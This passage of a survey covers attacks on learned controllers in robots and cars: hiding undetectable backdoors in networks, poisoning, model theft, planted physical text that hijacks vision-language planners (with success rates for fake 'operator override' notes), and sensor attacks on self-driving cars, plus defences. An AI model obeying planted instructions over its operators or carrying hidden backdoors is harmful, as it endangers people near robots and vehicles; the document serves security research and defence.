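Hiding a backdoor from that customer is harder, and the 2022 paper achieves it only for certain simple networks. One kind computes

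**h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))**

An honest supplier draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution, keeps them fixed, and fits the weights wᵢ to the data. The dishonest supplier draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that for a secret pattern k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to an input reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer.

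A supplier can plant a backdoor by running the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers the program uses. The customer can't detect the backdoor even with access to every parameter and all the training data, because telling the tampered numbers apart from untampered ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rely on that difficulty.

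The result is limited to a network with a single layer between input and output, unlike the deep networks that interpret camera images. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also subtract one version from the other to get k and use the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key gives little advantage in this construction, because an attacker without it can efficiently find changes that work even better.

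A signature hidden in the last digits of the pixel values could arrive intact in a network message, but printing, lighting and camera noise would probably destroy it on a road sign. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate small disturbances.

### Extending the theorem to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues' construction covers a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Models with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor lets the supplier find very different inputs to which the model responds almost identically, which could help to disguise one thing as another, but it doesn't reverse the model's answers.

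Choudhary and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including some that read traffic signs. They add a faint pattern to some of the parameters and cover it with random noise. On traffic signs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer in an average of 60.8 to 75.0 per cent of cases, depending on the network, but results varied widely between runs. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

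The theorem proves only that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from a clean model with the same kind of noise added, under a standard assumption about finding hidden patterns in noisy data. An honest supplier would have no reason to add that noise. A customer who could recognise it and rejected every model containing it would avoid this attack, but would also reject some clean models. The tampering also noticeably reduced some networks' accuracy on ordinary signs. One classifier's accuracy fell from 94.4 to 87.4 per cent, though another's fell only from 98.0 to 97.6.

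Someone who only contributes poisoned data has less power to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks in which the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

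### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also doesn't suit a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise and so can't specify the training in advance.

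Further training may have no effect, because a supplier can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the usual training method leaves its parameters unchanged. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, further training reduced the success rate of one traffic-sign backdoor from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent, but two backdoors in classifiers of everyday objects still worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

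*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach. Suppose the tank's owner distrusts the supplier's controller but knows that the correct score changes linearly with the water level. The correct score at 1.5 m must then be the average of the correct scores at 1.2 m and 1.8 m, or at any other two levels equally far above and below it. To find it, the owner asks the controller for the scores at several randomly chosen pairs of such levels and combines the results. The owner therefore never asks for the score at 1.5 m itself, where the supplier may have planted a false answer.

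Randomised smoothing, which can certify a classifier against small adversarial changes, is less useful here because it tests the model on inputs close to the original, and the supplier can corrupt the model's answers to all of those inputs together. The 2024 method avoids this problem, but it works only when the correct answers approximately follow a suitable mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody knows a comparable formula that relates one picture of a stop sign to others.

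### Stolen models

Model theft violates confidentiality but does not by itself change what a robot does. It matters for safety because it lets an attacker prepare other attacks offline. Han and colleagues used 204,800 queries to design their patch, which would be conspicuous on somebody else's robot but not on a private copy of its model. In both studies of bit flips on robots, the attacker also needs the model's parameters to work out which bits to flip.

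A thief may copy the model file from a server or extract it from a robot they have bought. They can also imitate a model by querying it. Someone who can send the tank's controller a reading and see whether the pump runs can find the switching point by halving the range from 0 to 2 m with each try. After 11 tries they know it to within a millimetre, which is enough to copy the controller's behaviour. A large model takes far more queries, and the copy is only approximate.

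Both AI models and conventional programs are easier to attack with a copy in hand. But a company can replace a leaked password in minutes, while replacing a stolen model requires training another, which may share many of the same weaknesses. Attackers often don't need to steal a model, because anyone can download OpenVLA and several other robot models. Operating data also needs protection because, CISA warns, intruders could use a plant's centrally stored data to design a more targeted attack on the process.

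### Signatures, attestation and inventories

A supplier can compute a cryptographic hash of a finished model and sign it. Before loading the file, the controller recomputes the hash and runs the model only if it matches the signed one. A match shows that the model is the one the supplier released, but it is no evidence that the model behaves well.

| Tampering route | Would a signature check at loading stop it? |
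|---|---|
| Replaced file | Yes, unless the attacker has the signing key |
| Harmful code in the file | Yes, if the attacker added it after signing |
| Compromised update | Only if the attacker can't get the update signed |
| Bits flipped in memory | No, because they change after the check |
| Dishonest supplier | No, because the supplier signs the tampered model |

An attacker can also reinstall an older, validly signed model with a known weakness, unless the controller refuses earlier versions. If customers convert a model to 8-bit integers or train it further, the supplier's signature no longer covers the resulting file, so they have to sign it themselves. A component that keeps learning after installation is harder to verify because its correct hash changes with every update.

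Remote attestation can cover a device's model as well as its software. The device's hardware signs a report of what it has loaded, and a trusted computer compares the report with what should be loaded. Repeating the check could reveal flipped bits, but delay is a problem here too, because hashing a 7 GB model at 1 GB a second takes seven seconds.

An inventory of AI components lists the models in a plant or product, with their versions, suppliers and training data. It serves the same purpose as a software inventory, which a company can use to find which of its servers use OpenSSL when somebody discovers a flaw like Heartbleed. Once somebody finds a backdoor in a model, the operator can use the inventory to identify which machines to examine, but the inventory can't reveal an unknown backdoor.

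The inventory should also record which public model each one started from, because an attack designed on that model may work on its derivatives, as Lu and colleagues' patch did. Without this record, the owner of a robot sold under another name may not realise that a warning about OpenVLA applies to it.

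## Instructions planted in a robot's surroundings

If a robot's software understands language, a stranger can write an instruction on a piece of paper and leave it where the robot's camera will see it. This can make the robot do the wrong thing even when its sensors are accurate and nobody has tampered with its training data or parameters.

### How robots came to read signs

The tank's level sensor sends the controller one number a minute, so a note taped to the tank has no effect on the pump. Most conventional robots are similar. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, these robots take sensor data, calls from other programs and goals in a fixed format, so a sentence on a wall can't change their task.

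This changed when researchers began using large language models as planners. In SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, a language model ranked a fixed list of the robot's skills by how useful each would be for a request in plain English, and another learned component estimated which would work in the current situation. Code as Policies (2023) had the model write a short control program instead. PaLM-E, also from 2023, was a vision-language model, meaning it took camera images as well as text. Vision-language-action models output the robot's movements directly.

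Such models are attractive because they can apply general knowledge to situations the robot was never trained for. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives unexpected layouts and lighting as examples. The models can also read, and the planner receives the user's task and the camera image as a single input, so any legible text in the image can influence the plan. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes robots that treat instructions written on a wall as legitimate commands.

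### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the CV, and the model does.

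This looks like SQL injection, a familiar attack on websites. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL code instead may get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The blank can hold only a value, so the database never runs the name as code.

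A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, or pieces of an image in a similar numerical form), and calculates what is likely to come next. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to give it less weight. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but nothing enforces the separation, because the model's response to the markers is learned. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

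David C prefers to compare this kind of attack to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The attack also closely resembles a forged memo that persuades a clerk to pay an invoice, since both exploit the reader's trust and need no software bug.

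The weakness comes from the learned component, and an AI office assistant that reads emails has it too. With a robot, an attacker can exploit it by holding up a sign in the street, without sending anything over a network. Robots also work in places full of signs they ought to obey.

### Which boundary breaks first

A planted sign may affect the image, then the robot's plan, then its movement, and finally whatever the robot hits. Here too, Liu, Guo and colleagues classify an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks. If the camera and the model read a sign correctly but the robot wrongly obeys it, the attack breaks the authority boundary, because a description of the surroundings was able to change the task. If the attacker falsifies the pixels, for instance with a laser, the attack breaks the sensor boundary first, even if the false pixels spell out a command. Their classification also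 places adversarial patches at the sensor boundary.

Planted instructions and false pixels need different defences. A more reliable camera would only help the robot read the planted sign, and a rule about who may give orders does nothing about false pixels. Text and similar content in the scene appear in 10 of the survey's 58 attack records but only 5 of its 61 defence records. Those counts measure research activity and are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

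Some signs contain no command. If someone paints "Police" on an ordinary car, a drone looking for a police car should read the word, but the sign is false, so it lacks veracity in Gollmann's sense. Limiting who may give the drone orders would not help.

### Signs for drones and cars

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI") assumes an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or its network but can put a readable sign in view. The attacker also knows the task and the developer's written instructions, and can test signs on the model beforehand. A search program looks for wording and colours that work on many pictures of the scene, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

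Burbano and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks:

- A drone making an emergency landing has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded one.
- A car controlled by a system called DriveLM should usually brake or stop, for instance for pedestrians, and the sign is meant to make it do something else.
- A drone running a program called CloudTrack looks for a police car, and the sign is on an ordinary car.

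The table gives the attack success rate on pictures that the search program had not used. The rate here is the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice.

| Task | Model | No sign | Attacker's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
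| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives success rates of up to 93 per cent, while its introduction gives 95.5. The highest average in the results is 92.5 per cent, which InternVL reached in the tracking task on pictures used in the search. On new driving pictures, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time even with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

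These rates come from tests on still pictures. In a flight simulation of the landing task, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when the sign was present.

Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs on a small robotic car, with a second vehicle parked in its way so that the correct command was to stop. Given photographs from the car's position, GPT-4o produced the command to proceed 87.8 per cent of the time when the sign was on the second vehicle, 92.5 per cent when it was off to the side and 4.3 per cent when there was no sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3, 42.1 and 17.4 per cent. One explanation generated by GPT-4o mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

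Both the wording and the appearance of a sign affected whether the attack succeeded. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the candidate phrases succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours, and a poor phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time. Optimising both phrase and colours gave a success rate of 72.8 per cent. This makes the first-boundary rule harder to apply, because a legible sign that works only in certain colours is partly an attack on perception.

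### A note on the sorting table

The trials on the robotic car compared the attacker's sign only with no sign, so they could not show how a harmless sign would have affected the model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a robot arm's table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They then gave the photograph to three vision-language models with an order to put a fruit in the blue basket. Each model returned a plan, but the arm did not carry out any of the plans.

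Twenty of the 21 notes tried to change the item or the basket, and the harmless one read "Have a nice day!" Testing each note ten times with every combination of three models, three table layouts and three wordings of the order took 5,670 trials. The attacks produced the item and basket that the attacker wanted in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never did, so clutter can't explain the result, although it could partly explain the results of the experiments with patches.

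The ranges in the next table cover the three wordings of the order.

| What the note does | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a basket or collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| States a new sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Claims to be an official update, override or safety notice | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
| Contradicts the order | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |

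Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the order given to the robot also stated a sorting rule, so more detailed instructions made the models easier to mislead. The most effective note, a fake order from the operator, succeeded in 80 per cent of trials across the three models, so the overall averages understate what an attacker could achieve by choosing the right note.

Samarakoon and colleagues also examined the models' explanations for their plans. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1 per cent of trials and obeyed it in 76.7 per cent of those. It therefore both mentioned and obeyed the note in 26.9 per cent of all trials, which accounts for almost its entire attack success rate. Qwen mentioned the note in 24.2 per cent of trials and obeyed it in only 20.7 per cent of those. These results suggest that models differ both in how often they notice text and in how often they obey it. However,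 the answer format required the models to choose a basket before giving their explanation, so a note could have influenced the choice without appearing in the explanation.

### Several robots with one planner

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes experiments in a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini planned for up to three robots. The system couldn't read text in its surroundings, so the experimenters added the planted text directly to the list of things a robot had observed. The reported attack success rates are therefore an upper bound, since a real camera would sometimes miss or garble the words.

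In tests with a single robot, text disguised as a kitchen notice led the robot to complete an average of 70 per cent of a two-step goal, which was to break a mug and an egg. A bare command led it to complete 20 per cent. When the goal was to put a knife in the microwave, which took four steps in the right order, the text disguised as a notice led it to complete only 15 per cent.

In the tests with two robots, text planted in the first robot's observations led the second to attempt the breaking action in all five runs, although its own observations were clean. Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the observations in the shared input, but the model receives all of them before it chooses any action. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model tended to assign the breaking action to the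 second robot regardless of which robot's observations contained the text.

Using a separate model call for each robot reduced the spread to the second robot from three runs in five to none, but the first robot still obeyed the text in its own observations. A more carefully worded text then spread through the robots' shared memory and affected the second robot's actions in one run out of five. With so few runs, the exact rates are unreliable. The attack could also be hard to notice, because in 13 of 30 runs with planted text and more than one robot, the team completed both its proper task and the attacker's goal. A supervisor who only checked that the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong.

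### A handwritten detour sign

Suppose a water main has burst and a road worker has written a detour sign on a board. The sign isn't on any map, has no digital signature and contradicts the passenger's instruction to drive straight on, but a self-driving car should obey it. An attacker who wanted to divert the car into a side street could write the same words on the same kind of board, so the car cannot distinguish the two signs by their text.

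Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem trust boundary confusion. In one of their edited street scenes, a model told to drive ahead turned right because of a billboard. In another, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. A model that resists planted text may be ignoring all text. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts, but it also followed only 3.7 per cent of the helpful ones.

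Chang and colleagues class a text as helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, and as misleading if it leads to danger or away from what the user wanted. That works for scoring an experiment, but a car has to decide before it knows the outcome. A human driver can't verify the worker's sign either, but can look for cones or a hole in the road and consider the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary detour wastes a few minutes, while ignoring a real closure could put the car in a trench. A sensible driver would also refuse to follow a sign that pointed off a quay, regardless of who wrote it.

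### Source checks, limits and filters

Checking the source of an instruction works best in closed settings. A warehouse robot could take orders only from logged-in operators and treat any writing it sees as labels, not commands. Burbano and colleagues point out that public streets and disaster zones have no fixed list of trusted people, and that self-driving cars already struggle with flaggers who direct traffic using signs. A city could publish digitally signed notices of road closures, but a worker may have to put up a sign for a burst water main before the city has published a notice.

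Another approach is to limit what text in the robot's surroundings may change. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger's sign could then make the car slow down or take another legal route, but not mount the pavement or unlock its doors. Liu, Guo and colleagues similarly want each piece of information to be labelled with its source, its age and what it may influence. The model can't reliably enforce such limits on itself, so a conventional program has to check its plans or actions. If a vision-language-action model produces movements directly, it may have no separate plan that shows which text caused a turn. Permitted actions can also help an attacker, since a robber may only need the car to make a legal turn into a quiet street.

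Under a stricter rule, text in the scene could only make a robot more cautious. The car would stop at the worker's sign but could not follow the detour. The rule would also give attackers an easy way to stop robots. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes halting them by playing safety alerts of one to five tokens through a loudspeaker. Removing words such as "stop" from what the robot hears would prevent this, but the robot would also miss a real warning from a worker whose sleeve was caught in it.

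Filtering text out of the image has the same drawback, because it also removes useful text. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all the text in their photographs, none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the success rate to 6.7 per cent with GPT-4o, 0.3 per cent with Gemini and zero with Qwen. Having the model check its plan in a second call reduced it to 4.1, 2.9 and zero per cent respectively. None of these defences hurt performance, but the task was sorting plastic fruit, which doesn't require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a robot handling medicines would need the labels. In an image-editing program, Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed every embedded instruction or warning, which blocked all the helpful texts as well as all the misleading ones.

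Chang and colleagues propose a separate judging step instead. One model call transcribes any text in the image, a second classifies it as helpful or misleading, and a third makes the plan. In the image-editing program with GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of simple misleading texts from 7.8 to 1.1 per cent and raised that of helpful ones from 55.9 to 99.0 per cent. In tests with seven models on image editing and on planning a robot's household tasks from pictures, simple misleading texts succeeded in an average of 2.46 per cent of cases. The tests with a real robot arm, edited street scenes and a drone landing were single demonstrations. In these, the system followed a wet-paint warning, ignored the billboard, stopped at the "Road Closed" sign and rejected a sign labelling a crowded roof safe for landing.

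The system could reject the roof sign because the people on the roof were visible, so the defense works as a plausibility check, like those used on sensor readings. It may miss a fake detour sign on an ordinary street if nothing in view contradicts the sign. The judge is also a language model that processes the attacker's text, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that text copied from an image can act as a new injection in later steps. Three successive model calls may also take too long for a car approaching a trench.

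## From a fooled component to a physical effect

Wong and colleagues' steering patches made a learned model predict the path the attacker wanted, but the simulated car stayed in its lane. The attack succeeded at the component level but failed at the system level, so fooling a model is not sufficient to cause physical harm.

Fooling a component is not necessary for a physical effect either. Ma, Guo and colleagues recount demonstrations in which researchers who had reached a car's internal network sent their own commands to its brakes and steering, overriding the driver. Some attacks work even when the car perceives its surroundings correctly. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 survey, describes a search for places where an object would make a car's planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. The car may recognise the object correctly and still not drive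 past it.

Harm can also happen without an attacker. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its software had detected about six seconds before the collision. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and never produced a reasonable plan to avoid the collision. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

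### Missed frames and missed signs

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times and only has to detect it early enough to brake. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks for hiding stop signs would still make a car fail to stop. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four object detectors found each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car that missed the sign at the same rates. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but no attack made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

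At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. At 15 to 20 metres away, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. That was enough for the car's tracking software, which follows an object through brief gaps in detection.

The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4 per cent, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

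Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears on a real approach. This raised the share of trials in which the car ran the stop sign by around 70 percentage points.

Few studies check for this gap. According to *AD²*, most earlier work on driving systems tested one module in isolation. Many cars combine several sensors, so a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has hidden from the lidar. However, the 2025 survey of sensor attacks found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against such a combination. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on moving hardware, where each action changes the camera's next image.

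### Thirty tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried attacks of this kind on four production car models. They list five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested. The car they call C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

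The experimenters reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers, known as RP2, SIB and FTE. They designed each attack on two public detectors because they had no access to the software in the cars. This produced six altered signs, which they tested on each of the five functions, for 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver.

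| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations were published attacks that hid stop signs from C2, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations, including every attack on C2's speed-limit recognition and on the other three cars, had no effect in any run. The overall success rate of 6.67 per cent therefore doesn't describe any of the cars.

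With only three runs per combination, an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three runs in about 30 per cent of cases. The comparison with 51.6 per cent is also uneven, because the original papers generally averaged results over video frames, while the car tests counted whole approaches to the sign. The tests also measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked, and a driver may still see a sign that the car fails to detect.

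Wang, Xie and colleagues then investigated why so many attacks failed. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as though the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, so one clear view of the sign is enough to defeat a hiding attack.

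Memory cannot fully explain why cars resisted the attacks. C1 no longer stored the sign after 20 seconds but still resisted all six attacks, while C2, the only car the attacks fooled, did have the memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor".

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Suppose a car has *n* separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and an attack works at each moment with probability *p*, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success at all *n* moments. Faking a sign, by making the car detect one that isn't there, fails only if it fails at all of them. The chances of success are therefore

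**hiding: pⁿ**

**faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Detection moments | Hiding attack that works 90% of the time | Faking attack that works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The number of chances a car has to store a sign depends on its speed. If the car can detect the sign from 45 metres away and takes one second to store it, the car has about 20 chances at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, but about three at 30 mph. Wang, Xie and colleagues assume two to five for normal driving. Their slow test speed may therefore have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road.

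In practice *p* changes with distance, so the full formulas multiply together separate probabilities for each part of the approach. An attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but it would always fail to hide an object and always succeed in faking one.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to detection rates they had measured outdoors, RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent. RP2 worked on every frame between 25 and 30 metres but on only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The success rate of SIB's hiding attack fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. The faking attack from the same original paper had about a third of the hiding attack's average success rate per frame, but its success rate under the new formula was 87.6 per cent. These figures are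 for an attacker who had the detector's parameters.

The sticker, the light and the model stay the same throughout an approach, and the picture changes only gradually, so a detector that misses the sign at one moment will probably miss it at the next. The formulas ignore this because they treat the moments as independent. If an attack either succeeded at every moment or failed at every moment, the rates would stay at 90 and 10 per cent however many moments there were. The formulas therefore probably understate the chance of hiding a sign and overstate the chance of faking one.

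The rooftop results are consistent with this, since every combination worked either in all three runs or in none. With 20 independent moments in each run, an attack would need about a 99 per cent chance of working at each moment to have an even chance of succeeding in all three runs. The number of moments, *n*, is also uncertain, because the outdoor calculations averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and *n* varies by a factor of 20 across that range.

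A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested faking on production cars. The attack used an image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs, although only 21 per cent of people surveyed made the same mistake. Two production cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of drives. This fits the prediction that faking is easier, but the study again measured only what the cars displayed.

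The simulations also tested whether fake stop signs would make the car brake. Earlier fake signs never made the simulated car stop, mainly because its software recognised them only at short range. The new sign, which the software recognised from much farther away, made the car stop in all ten runs. A single false detection can therefore stop the car only if it comes early enough for the car to act on it.

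### Small pushes that add up

Memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide something, but other parts of a control system can amplify a small error. The filters that cars use to combine sensor readings and track objects usually correct a fault that lasts for one frame, but according to the survey of sensor attacks, a sustained fault can lead to the same wrong decision repeatedly. Attackers who forge satellite navigation signals often begin with a tiny position error and let it grow, much as in the slow attack on the tank's level sensor.

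One component can also make another's error more serious. An attacker can use a laser to create a ghost car in a lidar's data, but placing it within five metres of a modern lidar is difficult, and a ghost farther away is easier to create. If the distant ghost appears to move steadily towards the victim's path, the prediction software calculates that it will soon collide with the victim's car, and the car brakes hard. The attacker has to keep the ghost moving consistently over many frames, which is much harder than fooling the lidar once.

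Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, used accumulated steering errors to lead a self-driving car off its route. The attacker drives ahead of the victim car with a screen mounted on the back of their own. Each pattern on the screen shifts the victim car's steering by a certain angle, and a camera monitors the response. If the victim car turns too little, the screen switches to a stronger pattern. The victim car keeps obeying traffic rules, so a passenger who doesn't know the city may notice nothing.

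In simulation, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs. The steering moved in the intended direction after only 73.3 per cent of pattern changes with one program and 78.8 per cent with the other. The attack could succeed more often than the individual pattern changes because the attacker saw each failure and corrected it.

The victim also kept trying to return to its own route. Across both programs, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 trials with one intersection and in 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of decisions the attacker must control and to the victim's attempts to recover. Some of the failures, however, came from simulator crashes or from traffic that separated the two cars.

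### Choosing where to push

The screen on the back of the car reacts to whatever the victim does. An attacker could also plan several steps ahead, accepting a detour now to exploit a weaker component later. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), published in November, presents a mathematical model of this kind of planning.

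They describe the system as a set of states. Their simplified self-driving car can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. In each state, it uses certain learned models to choose an action, which determines the next state. The attacker wants to bring the car into a target state, such as "stopped", and in each state s tries to force one action, a†. The probability that the car then moves to state s′ is

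**T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) · 1{T(s, a†) = s′} + (1 − α(s, a†)) · Σₐ P(a | s) · 1{T(s, a) = s′}**

Here α(s, a†) is the probability that the attacker forces action a†, and T(s, a) is the state to which action a leads. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. P(a | s) is the probability that the car takes action a without interference. The part before the plus sign covers a successful attack, and the part after it covers a failed one, when the car does what it would have done anyway.

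The attacker receives a reward of 1 for being in the target state and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so reaching the target sooner is worth more. The attacker's task is then a Markov decision process, for which standard methods calculate the best action in every state.

Suppose the car is keeping its lane and the attacker can make it stop either by way of decelerating or by way of parking. The attacker has a 0.5 chance of forcing the first step on either route. The chance of forcing the second step is 0.2 from decelerating and 0.8 from parking. The attacker gets one attempt at each step, and the car makes no progress towards stopping by itself, so the part of the equation after the plus sign contributes nothing. The chances of success are

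**by way of decelerating: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10**

**by way of parking: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40**

The attacker should therefore choose parking. One sentence in the paper appears to favour the route whose second step is less likely to succeed, but according to the equation, the route whose second step is more likely to succeed is better.

The attacker's choice in the lane-keeping state thus depends on models that the car may not use in that state. If parking relies on satellite navigation, for example, a weakness in that navigation affects what the attacker does on the open road. An engineer who tested only the lane-keeping models would find the two first steps equally easy to force and could not predict which one the attacker would choose.

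The car's normal behaviour can also help the attacker. If a decelerating car comes to a stop by itself with probability 0.9, the second step on that route succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. The whole route then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46, which is better than parking. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the car's behaviour instead hinders the attacker. The car tends to drive around obstacles, so a single fake obstacle won't stop it, and the attacker may have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

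If a failed attempt leaves the car in the same state and the attacker can try again, both routes in the original example will eventually succeed. The route through decelerating takes an average of 1/0.5 + 1/0.2 = 7 attempts, and the one through parking takes 1/0.5 + 1/0.8 = 3.25. Parking is still the better route because of the discount factor, but the unlikely second step through decelerating now delays the attacker instead of making success unlikely.

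Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, and they did not measure any of these probabilities on a real car. The model gives each attack a fixed chance of success in each state, regardless of what the camera sees. It also leaves out failed attacks that make the car do something neither the attacker nor the designer intended. The attacker has to know all the system's states and transitions, but a car controlled directly by one large neural network may not have an explicit list of them.

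### Four claims about closed loops

Ma, Guo and colleagues argue that many failures of robots and self-driving cars come from how their parts interact, rather than from a flaw in the language model or the machinery. Their survey's four general claims rest on other researchers' studies.

**A correct decision can be physically unsafe.** A robot may correctly understand an instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly, then accelerate so hard that the glass slips or breaks. This problem also applies to hand-written controllers. A program can close the right valve at the right time and still burst a pipe by closing it too fast.

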